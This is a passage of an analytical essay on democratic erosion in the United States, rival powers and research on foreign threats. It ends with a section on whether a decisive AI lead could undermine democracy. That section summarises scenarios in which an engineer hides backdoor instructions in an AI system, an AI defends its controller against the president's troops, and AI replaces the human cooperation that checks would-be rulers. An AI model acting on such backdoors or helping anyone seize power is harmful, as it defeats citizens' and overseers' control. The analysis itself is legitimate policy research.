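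Comparison with other countries favours the domestic explanations. *Global Challenges to Democracy* (Roberts, Bunce and colleagues) lists serious erosion in Hungary, Poland, Venezuela, Brazil, India, Benin, Turkey and Tunisia. None of these countries dominates the world, so supremacy is clearly not necessary for erosion. Canada, Norway and West Germany also lost the Soviet threat, which was closer to Norway and West Germany than to the United States, but they have not suffered comparable erosion. A defender of the foreign explanation would have to argue that losing a rival is dangerous mainly for the dominant country or for a country that is already deeply divided.

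### What current ratings measure

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, combines experts' ratings of many features of each country's politics. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put the country 51st out of 179. V-Dem estimates a 68 per cent chance that the true 2025 score is between 0.51 and 0.62. The fall was the largest in one year for the United States since the data begin in 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 followed a larger drop.

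Most of the fall was in checks on the president. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, their lowest level in over a hundred years. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor subjects. His administration also cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, which the 1974 act was meant to stop. Freedom of expression fell to its lowest level since the end of the Second World War.

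V-Dem notes that the overall score is back to its 1965 level, but for different reasons. In 1965 southern states were still keeping most Black citizens from voting. In 2025 nearly all adult citizens could vote, but Congress rarely questioned what the president did.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, surveys hundreds of colleagues several times a year and asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) puts it at 60 in July 2026, close to the lowest point of Trump's first term. Asked to describe the system, 55 per cent of the experts chose free elections with moderate checks, and 41 per cent chose unfair elections with weak checks. The Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky took the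 more pessimistic view in an October 2026 interview, *Steve Levitsky on the slide into “competitive authoritarianism”* (Rupar and Benson, 2026), but called the change "quite reversible".

Other measures also fell. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes a study by the intergovernmental body International IDEA that rated American democracy at its lowest in fifty years of data. For July to October, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) classes one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. But the size of the fall varies a lot between measures. According to figures collected by the Pew Research Center, Freedom House's yearly score for the United States fell by only 3 points out of 100 in 2025, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by 0.2 out of 10.

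These disagreements give some support to critics of expert ratings. As Roberts and colleagues explain, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng worry that experts' standards may change over time, so that the same behaviour gets a lower score after years of alarming news. *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, from the opinion site Liberty Nation, makes the simpler complaint that the experts lean left. Most American political scientists do, and Bright Line Watch acknowledges that its experts' past forecasts were too pessimistic.

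Bias probably does not explain the whole decline. The experts raised their ratings between 2025 and July 2026, while Trump was still president, so the ratings did not simply reflect their opinion of him. Some of the evidence, such as the cancelled spending, is also documented fact. The direction of change since 2024 is well supported, but comparisons across decades, including the one with 1965, are much less reliable than the exact figures suggest.

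### What the November 2026 midterms showed

V-Dem scores elections only in election years, so its 2025 rating still relies on the 2024 election, which it considers free and fair. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the November 2026 congressional elections a critical test. Several states had redrawn their districts to help one party, and Trump kept making unsupported claims of widespread fraud.

Whatever had happened to other checks, voters could still take control of Congress away from President Trump's allies in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reported that Democrats had won more than 40 Republican districts and would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. By 22 November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so redrawing districts had not saved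 the Republican majority.

Trump first said he was willing to accept the midterm results. A few days later he shared posts that cast doubt on them (Mollman, *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results*, 2026). On 9 November he posted a message asking whether anybody really believed the election was honest (Schneid, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*, 2026). Not all of his party followed him. The day after the vote, a county official in Arizona told fellow Republicans to stop denying election results (News From The States, *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*, 2026).

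The new majority can investigate the administration and refuse to pass its budgets, but it cannot easily change the law. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 32 House Republicans and 13 Senate Republicans. Chatham House's *What the US midterms could mean for Trump’s power* (2026) warned in September that Democratic gains would not necessarily constrain Trump. CFR's *Midterm Elections Are Eight Months Away* made a similar point about foreign policy, where he had interpreted his powers broadly in imposing tariffs and attacking Iran. It added that Congress could make his decisions more politically damaging for him.

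The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will be a good test of the party-sorting explanation. If that explanation is right, legislative oversight should recover quickly, although nothing about America's foreign rivals will have changed. If oversight stays weak under a hostile majority, the presidency has probably gained powers that Congress can no longer take back by ordinary means.

### Whether the timing fits

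If losing the Soviet rival caused the erosion, American ratings should have fallen after 1991 and perhaps recovered as China grew stronger. The figures Pew Research Center collected for 2005 to 2025 show almost the reverse.

| Year | Foreign rivalry | V-Dem (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | No equal; wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | 0.79 | 93 |
| 2008 | No equal; both wars continue | 0.85 | 94 |
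| 2015 | China builds island bases in the South China Sea | 0.85 | 90 |
| 2017 | A new American security strategy treats China and Russia as rivals | 0.75 | 86 |
| 2020 | Trade conflict with China | 0.73 | 83 |
| 2023 | Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China | 0.79 | 83 |
| 2025 | The trade war escalates | 0.57 | 81 |

V-Dem's score for the United States was highest from 2008 to 2015, when the country had been without an equal for about twenty years. It then fell as competition with China became the main concern of American foreign policy. From the table alone, a reader might conclude that China's rise had harmed American democracy, as Hamilton's theory would suggest.

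Who holds the presidency explains the pattern better than either version of the foreign explanation. The score fell by 0.28 between 2015 and 2025, and the falls in 2017 and 2025, the first years of Trump's two terms, add up to 0.26. Changes in other years were smaller and nearly cancel out. The score rose from 0.73 to 0.79 between 2020 and 2023, while rivalry with China was growing. The experts in Bright Line Watch's July survey expect the next president to matter just as much. On average, they predicted a rating of 49 in 2032 if a Republican with Trump's endorsement wins in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins.

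Supporters of the view that a republic needs a rival could reply that the effects of losing one take decades to appear. Bitter partisanship did grow in the 1990s, and the House impeached Clinton in 1998, but the theory gives no reason to expect a delay of 25 years rather than five. Samuels argues, more convincingly, that China is the wrong kind of rival because Americans neither fear it as they feared the Soviet Union nor compete with it over who treats their citizens better. This explains why China's rise did not help, but not why ratings stayed high for so long after the Soviet collapse. Rachel Myrick has tested the link between foreign threats and party conflict more directly.

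China's rise does not explain the executive's gains very well either. The spending cuts, the attacks on universities and the pressure on the press were mostly about domestic opponents, and many of the tariffs hit allies. But supremacy and rivalry had left laws that a president could use for such purposes. Trump based many of his 2025 tariffs on a 1977 act for foreign economic emergencies, which Congress had passed partly to restrain presidents. After the Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2026, he imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. V-Dem considers this a way of circumventing the court, though using another power Congress has granted is not the same as defying a ruling. Truman also had another law available when he lost the steel case in 1952 but chose not to use it.

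## What modern studies show about foreign threat and democracy

The American record since 1991 covers one country and the loss of one rival, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effects of that loss from those of everything else that changed in the same years. Political scientists have tried to address this by studying threats that come and go more often. Some ask whether a foreign threat makes hostile political parties more united, and others ask whether threatened democracies are more likely to fail.

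### Whether threats unite Americans

Rachel Myrick objects that writers took the idea of a unifying enemy from the Cold War and then cited the Cold War as proof of it. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) instead examines many smaller threats, starting with how members of Congress talked about them. Myrick studied speeches because few votes concern a particular enemy. Between 2000 and 2015, the United States went through four nuclear crises with North Korea, but Congress held only 18 recorded votes on the country, while members discussed it in 4,468 speeches.

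Myrick collected speeches from 1873 to 2017 about thirty countries that had at some point caused a security crisis for the United States, and used computer programs to predict each speaker's party from the words. Accuracy near 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, would mean that Republicans and Democrats talked about a country in much the same way. Accuracy was usually about 73 per cent, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points during a crisis with the country in question. This drop disappeared when she compared countries within the same Congress, which removes the effect of that Congress's overall partisanship. The results were similar for crises that turned violent or involved the Soviet Union, though a handful of crises before 1940 do seem to have brought the parties closer.

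One weakness of this method is that two parties can use different words and still support the same policy. But the differences in wording often reflected real disputes. In 2015 and 2016, for example, "billion" was one of the words that most distinguished Republican speeches about Iran from Democratic ones, because Republicans were attacking President Obama for returning $1.7 billion in frozen assets and interest.

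For the public, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure how much better the president's own party rated him than the other party did. She used this gap as a proxy for affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, as distinct from disagreement over policy. During a crisis the gap shrank by 0.08, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. If nobody gave a neutral answer, the gap in approval would have narrowed by four percentage points. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of the effect had gone and the rest could have been chance. By comparison, an election year widened the gap by 0.12.

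Of the shocks in her data, the attacks of September 2001 came closest in scale to the Soviet threat. They reduced hostility between the parties, but within two years partisanship was higher than ever before by both of her measures.

In June 2019 Myrick ran an experiment with 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing, and the rest read a short report about the danger from China, based on a real intelligence assessment. Some were told that the report came from nonpartisan experts, others that it came from the Trump administration. Republicans and Democrats who read the experts' version differed over how threatening China was only about a third as much as those who read nothing. Those who read the Trump version differed twice as much as those who read nothing. Their gap over whether using military force against China was acceptable also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage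 points.

Neither version clearly changed how people felt about their own party compared with the other. Those who read nothing rated their own party 53 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The gap was about two degrees smaller among those who read either version, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The effect of Trump's name may have depended on when the experiment was run. Researchers repeated it in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding a version that quoted the Biden administration. Support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and less trade with China, rose in both parties regardless of who gave the warning. By then both parties had come to see China as a threat, so people were probably more willing to believe a warning from the other side. But the warnings did not measurably reduce hostility between the parties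 on any of four measures, which included trust and social distance.

Another experiment did find a small fall in affective polarization. Kaiser and Seier (2023), in *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, had 1,403 Americans read a news article. People who read about the danger from Russia's invasion of Ukraine rated the two parties 2.9 degrees closer together than people who read about raindrops on car windshields. In a game that tested willingness to compromise for real money, they were also about 6.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate, up from 40 per cent, whichever party the other player supported.

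This result is compatible with Myrick's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her estimate for the experts' report runs from a fall of about 6.5 degrees to a rise of about 2.3, so a true fall of three degrees would fit both experiments. Reminding Americans of an enemy may well reduce their dislike of the other party, by perhaps a twentieth of the usual gap.

Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us and Them*, found that vivid descriptions of the Chinese threat reduced polarisation only when people also learned that policymakers in both parties agreed about the threat. If that is right, a foreign rival does little to unite the public unless leaders agree first. Kaiser and Seier, however, found no clear difference when the article in their study stressed the parties' disagreement over Ukraine.

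### Why unity might not protect checks

A threat that united the parties could still weaken the checks on a president. Myrick explains that one way it might unite them is by making the opposition defer to a president who knows more about the danger. Schlesinger complained about this kind of deference.

Unity can have other harmful effects. The people united by Schwartz and Tierney's warnings also became more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. Sambanis and Lee (2025), in *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?*, found that a threat made Americans identify more with their nation, but mostly by making them more hostile to foreigners. The threat did not generally weaken their party loyalty.

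Merkel (2026), in *Democracy as a Security Asset*, reviewed three decades of research for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad. She found strong evidence that people who feel unsafe become more willing to accept strong leaders and limits on civil liberties, and moderate evidence that security threats gradually expand executive power.

Polarisation also weakens checks. For her 2025 book *Polarization and International Politics*, which she discusses in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine how Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle a foreign crisis as president. People tended to approve of a policy when their own party's candidate chose it and to disapprove of the same policy when the other party's candidate did. A president has little to fear from voters who judge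 this way. Myrick thinks a polarised Congress is also less able to restrain a president.

So a rival would have to reduce party loyalty without making people defer to the president, and none of these experiments found a threat that did this. Myrick notes that Republicans and Democrats still often agree on sanctions, military spending and technological competition. A rival can apparently lead the parties to agree on how to oppose it without changing their other conflicts.

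### Territorial threats and failed democracies

Comparisons between countries give more support to the view that foreign danger harms democracy. Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, estimated the threat neighbours posed to the territory of every democracy with a land border between 1946 and 2016, including threats that had not led to fighting. Democracies failed more often where the threat was high, even after they allowed for other common causes of failure. Their explanation is close to Hintze's account of Prussia. They argue that leaders defend the homeland by concentrating power in the executive and building large land armies, and that both changes make it easier to overturn a democracy.

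Two of the same researchers, Gibler and Tir, have argued that settled borders help produce democracy. In *Settled Borders and Regime Type* (2010), they wrote that earlier work had generally failed to show that peace leads to democracy, and suspected that it had confused real peace with a mere absence of fighting. In *Rethinking Kantian Peace*, they use "positive territorial peace" to mean the trust and cooperation that follow when two states both accept their border. They identify it by peaceful transfers of territory, since giving up land is a sacrifice that shows good faith. In their account, states that settle their borders tend to shrink their armies and become more democratic. *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering* extends this argument to explain why democracies are often found next to each other.

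A dominant state might not get this benefit. A neighbour too weak to recover lost land may still want it back, which gives the stronger state a reason to keep an army on the border. Many French people, for example, never accepted Germany's annexation of Alsace and Lorraine in 1871. The two countries did not fight each other again for 43 years, but both kept large conscript armies.

Rivalry also seems to divide countries more than it unites them. Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020), in *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, studied countries with lasting rivals, whether or not they were fighting. These countries had more unrest, whereas Sallust would have expected less. Their governments also faced more challenges and relied more on repression.

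In *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) suggested that foreign threats might both increase and reduce repression, meaning political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. A threat gives leaders an excuse to attack their opponents. But it also gives them a reason to collect more taxes, and a government with more money can pay and supervise its police better. Their example is Ukraine, which introduced a war tax and reformed its civil service after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and charged a leading pro-Russian politician with treason in 2021.

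They tested this on developing countries from 1980 to 2016, comparing each country with itself over time. They found both effects, but the harmful one was much larger. When they added rich countries, in the study's appendix, the direct effect of threat on repression was 0.303, and stronger government offset only 0.010 of it, about a thirtieth. Before that offset, an increase in threat of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) raised repression by about 0.18 standard deviations. The direct effect was smaller in democracies than elsewhere, 0.26 against 0.42, but still clear. Jailing and torturing people differs from weakening courts or elections, although governments that do one often do the other.

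### Weak democracies, uncertain measures and rare events

Weak democracies may attract threats. A state with an old claim to its neighbour's land has good reason to press it when the neighbour's government is about to fall. The threat would then come before the failure without having caused it. Comparing a country with its own past controls for lasting differences such as geography, but not for a government's recent loss of control. Researchers also know little about how foreign states react to divisions in a democracy. Myrick and Wang note in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* that even the common claim that American polarisation emboldens rivals rests on untested assumptions.

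Democracies under severe territorial threat are also rare. According to *Why don't democracies fight each other?*, democracies generally do not have territorial disputes, or the claims that lead to them. The few exceptions have had very different histories. India and Israel have kept competitive elections through several wars with their neighbours, except during India's emergency rule in 1975–77. In contrast, soldiers took power in Pakistan in 1958 and South Korea in 1961. With so few cases, the result may depend heavily on a handful of countries.

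Threat is hard to measure as well. Artabe and colleagues combined six signs of it:

- a lasting rivalry with another state
- a territorial claim
- a position between two rivals
- the number of land borders
- military spending by neighbours who are not allies
- the time since another state last targeted the country in a military dispute

When they used another team's index, based on the estimated probability of a deadly dispute, they found no relationship between threat and repression. They have good reason to prefer their own index, which better tracks changes within a country. Still, their finding is less secure than its statistical significance suggests, because it disappears when a different reasonable index is used.

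Democratic failures are rare too, which makes a real effect of threat hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that 2 per cent of safe democracies fail in a typical year, and 3 per cent of threatened ones. Researchers who observed thirty threatened democracies for ten years each should expect nine failures, compared with six if threat had no effect. But even if it had no effect, they would see nine or more failures about 15 per cent of the time.

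Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers randomly assign who reads the warning. But reading about China for a few minutes is very different from living beside a hostile army, and even more different from seeing an enemy disappear and then living without one for thirty years.

### Ordinary safety is not dominance

The biggest gap in this research is that almost all of it compares more threat with less, while studying supremacy requires comparing ordinary safety with decisive dominance. Costa Rica is an example of ordinary safety. It abolished its army in 1948 after a civil war and has been a stable democracy since. It has no provinces to govern and no generals with distant commands, and it depends on the goodwill of stronger countries, which gives foreigners some influence over a government that starts to break its own laws. A dominant republic has large forces and commitments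 abroad, and no stronger country to answer to. If safety helped Costa Rica, that is weak evidence about the effect of supremacy on Rome or the United States.

Many other safe democracies have had American protection, which is partly why Artabe and colleagues left rich countries out of their main sample. Researchers can learn something from those countries about living under a friendly dominant power, but not about being the dominant power.

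Bafumi and Parent (2012), in *International polarity and America's polarization*, come closest to testing dominance itself. They compared America's relative power with its political polarisation from 1945 to 2005, and concluded that greater relative power substantially increased both polarisation and income inequality. This fits the view that a republic needs a rival. But they studied only one country over 61 years, and any other trend with a similar shape, such as party sorting, would fit the rise in polarisation about as well.

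Bafumi and Parent also expected polarisation to decline as China rose to challenge the United States. China has become much stronger since 2005, but so far the American parties have not moved closer together. Bafumi and Parent could answer that China is not yet an equal.

### What this means for the three views

Modern studies somewhat weaken the view that a republic needs a rival. They find that an ordinary foreign threat does little to reduce party hostility in the modern United States, and that rivalry elsewhere tends to bring more unrest. However, Sallust's claim was mainly about leaders who limit their quarrels because they fear a divided state might be destroyed. None of the crises since 1953 gave American politicians much reason to fear conquest, and the experiments measured dislike between voters rather than violence between leaders. Myrick suggests that threats may have more effect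 in small states or those with hostile neighbours.

Artabe and colleagues' work on taxation slightly supports the idea that rulers grant rights when they need people's help. They expect leaders who depend on taxes to pay more attention to what taxpayers want. But the benefit was tiny, and in democracies they could not distinguish it from zero.

These studies barely test the view that the means of supremacy harm democracy, because none of them measures long commands, private profits from conquest or secret agencies. But Karreth and colleagues think that large land armies are one reason threatened democracies fail. If so, a republic that keeps a large army after defeating its rivals may remain at risk. Researchers could test this by comparing democracies safe from foreign threats that have large armies with those that have small ones.

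The view that foreign threats endanger democracy has the best support, but mainly for threats from neighbours who want a country's land. The United States has not faced a serious threat of that kind for more than a century, so studies of territorial threats do not show that the Soviet collapse made American institutions safer or that China's rise has endangered them. They also do not show that dominance adds to the benefits of safety. A democracy might gain a great deal from settled borders but nothing more from being able to defeat all its rivals.

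## Whether a decisive lead in AI would resemble earlier supremacy

No modern democracy has been able to defeat all its rivals without risking its own destruction, but some AI executives and researchers think advanced AI could soon change this. Most of them are referring to artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and comparisons with earlier cases.

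### From a lead in AI to military dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in a decisive lead expect it to come about. AI would take over the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on the quality of the AI doing the research rather than on human experts, so the country with the best AI would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing. That country would use its AI to design and run new weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences that can stop a nuclear strike, and cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate. It would then shut down its rivals' AI projects, by threats or by force, with little loss to itself.

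A decisive lead in AI would be hard to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the advance would have to be sudden, because slower progress would give rivals time to copy it or attack the project before it succeeded. The advance would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a rival with even a few surviving missiles could still destroy American cities. The atomic bomb was also a sudden advance, but the American monopoly on it was never decisive and lasted only four years.

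Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that a decisive AI system is possible from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort. He doubts the second because much greater power often fails to give control, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. With a lead in AI, the United States might be able to win a war against China but not to impose its values on the Chinese without unacceptable losses. Such a lead could still amount to decisive dominance.

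### Davidson's argument from growth

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes how a country could gain dominance without war. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more chips and robots, which act as additional workers. Those workers produce more output, which can be used to build still more of them, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

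In his simplest model, a country's output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. This means that the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that both grow by 3 per cent a year keep the same relative size forever. In Davidson's model the larger one pulls away. For example, suppose that two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and grow at first by 6 and 4 per cent a year:

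| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output before the end of year 17, so it must stop holding at some point. Davidson's argument requires only that growth keep speeding up long enough to make the gap enormous.

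Countries that trade freely grow together. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. It could also threaten to do so to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of the world's output on its own. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one-third to eight-thirds, because multiplying the current American share of a quarter by eight would give twice the world's output. Britain's rise is weak evidence about whether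 a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output can pass a half, because Britain started from a very small share and never produced much more than a tenth.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes every part of its own computer chips. Davidson imagines output falling by two-thirds everywhere. That would leave each side's share of the total unchanged, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months.

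The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States. Foreign engineers can take robots apart, and foreign companies can train their own AI on the answers an American system gives its customers. Publicity can also help rivals, and he thinks a graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build.

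Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies would profit by renting their AI to, say, German manufacturers. The new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

Davidson therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He can imagine an American-led alliance doing this against authoritarian states, or a small group doing it after seizing power in the United States, since the group could ban whatever trade it liked. In the second case, democratic erosion would lead to dominance, the reverse of the usual warning about Rome.

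Exclusion also sets a precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Later, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and the majority could keep shrinking to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people. Anyone invited to join the first majority should expect to end up in a later minority, and might prefer a rule against excluding anybody.

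Davidson suggests that people might go ahead anyway, either accepting the risk or using AI to make promises that nobody could break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop any part of the economy from breaking away.

Roman history gives some reason to doubt that a shared cause is enough to hold allies together. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus agreed to rule together and avenge Caesar. Octavian pushed Lepidus out in 36 BC and defeated Antony five years later. A strong government is not very reassuring either, because the power to stop 51 per cent of the economy from abandoning the rest would also let whoever controls the government exclude some citizens.

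Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with roughly $400 trillion for everyone else. When he first published the argument, he expected machinery to take about a year to double once AI reached human level, though he has since become less sure it would be that slow. A state or company could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

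### The case for democratic leadership

The best-known supporters of a democratic lead think that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever the United States does. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes this case in *2028* (2026). It argues that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and that this responsibility belongs with elected governments, not with the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to spy on and punish others, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI could remove that limit. It could also change the military balance quickly, because a government could deploy a new model within weeks.

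Anthropic adds that a close race would be dangerous in itself. Companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead would give democracies time to be careful and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

The company thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly because they control most of the advanced chips. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. In its good scenario for 2028, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting AI faster in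 its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would have to reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally, he says, the whole world eventually would.

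Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks the government to tighten controls on chips, promote American AI abroad, and act against distillation (training one model on another's answers). These policies would hurt its Chinese competitors or help American companies sell their products. That is a reason to check the company's claims against other sources, but it doesn't make them false. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing of advanced models and a government power to block their release, which would burden Anthropic too.

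This is a modern version of Hamilton's argument that safety allows a country to be free, and its weakest point is assuming that the leading country will still be a democracy after it wins. Anthropic's paper lists political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts in the competition, but says it will not focus on it. Amodei takes the problem more seriously. He warns that an army of automated drones could obey illegal orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and he doubts that governments or companies can safely have complete control of such AI.

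### Why winning could cost a democracy its freedom

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that an AI system able to defeat China's armed forces would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup would become much easier for the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services, if they controlled the system. A race makes this worse because the winner has to work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Amadori and colleagues warn that even a single engineer could hide instructions in the system that let him take control of it later.

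The argument works only if the same system is useful both against foreign rivals and at home. A submarine armed with nuclear missiles can deter China but can't be used to arrest a judge. An AI system good enough to plan a war, break into computers and direct thousands of drones could probably do both. If AI turns out to give only a modest military advantage, the danger at home is smaller, but there is also less reason to race for a lead.

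A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, takes the argument further with a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the project's head decides to keep it. If the president sends troops to seize the data centres, the AI defeats them. If Congress orders the project's head to hand it over, he refuses. Democracy then survives only if he wants it to. The essay assumes that the AI reliably does what its controller wants, so solving the technical problem of control would not help.

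The author sees two possible solutions. AI might improve slowly, with control widely shared, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But sharing AI widely makes it easier to misuse. Alternatively, AI might refuse orders that violated people's rights. That would require building in a loyalty that nobody could later change, which would be dangerous if the designers had made a mistake.

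In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, that could occur without anyone planning a coup. In his scenario, the American government tries to stay ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, investing in them and protecting their secrets. This support lets the companies borrow cheaply and buy up power plants, chip makers and other businesses. Once their customers have replaced most of their staff with AI, the companies raise prices and take most of the profit.

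The AI companies then gain power over the government. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more people need help, so the government has to bargain with the companies for money. The companies could also punish a critic by secretly giving him a worse version of their AI, which would be hard to prove.

Carvalho's economic scenario depends on advanced AI staying expensive. He acknowledges that DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, made such extreme concentration less likely. But he thinks another danger would remain even if everybody could afford AI, because the rich and powerful would no longer need other people's work.

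### What would carry over from earlier cases

The loss of a rival, which Sallust blamed for Rome's troubles, would probably matter least. Foreign threats have done little to unite American parties in recent decades, so the United States would have little such unity to lose. Politicians could also keep warning about China, since a rival that is behind can always catch up. A lead that depends on preventing copying would give the government a permanent reason to keep secrets, restrict what companies sell and watch its own researchers. The Atomic Energy Act had some of these effects while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

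The armies that win supremacy are a better parallel for AI. Sulla's soldiers followed him to Rome, though all except one of his senior officers refused. A commander of automated forces would not need to persuade soldiers or officers, or promise anyone land. But Caesar spent almost nine years in Gaul, out of the Senate's reach, while the computers that ran an American AI army would mostly be in data centres at home. They would be easier for courts and police to reach than a general in the provinces, provided that the officials who ran them still obeyed the law.

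Roman citizens may also have lost influence once foreign wealth meant the state no longer needed their property tax. A government funded mainly by payments from a few AI companies would likewise have less reason to listen to ordinary taxpayers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the Gulf oil states, whose rulers have grown rich without introducing democracy. If chips and data resemble oil in this respect, economic growth may do little to protect democracy.

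Methods of control used abroad would be easier to bring home than those from the Philippines were, because a police force can copy surveillance software without hiring veterans. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after public unrest and that it helped them prevent further unrest. This is direct evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its own people, but it doesn't show that AI would turn a democracy into a dictatorship, because China was already authoritarian.

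Hamilton's hope that safety from foreign enemies would protect freedom at home fits AI poorly. Britain's navy was of little use against the king's own subjects, but the AI systems that protected a country from attack could also read its citizens' messages, run its prisons and write its propaganda. A government that no longer feared invasion could disband its army to save money, but it would have little reason to switch off AI that was also running its economy.

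### Governing without people's cooperation

The biggest difference from earlier cases is that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whom every ruler has needed until now. The people Roman emperors relied on could still turn against them. The emperor Galba refused to pay his guards a bonus promised in his name, and they murdered him in AD 69. An American president also depends on millions of people who could resign, strike or disobey.

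Workers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, even when the army will not intervene. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the German army's commanders declined to fight them. The coup collapsed within a week because workers went on strike across the country and many officials would not carry out the rebels' orders. If AI systems had been running the railways, power stations and ministries, the rebels might have been able to govern without these people once they had the passwords.

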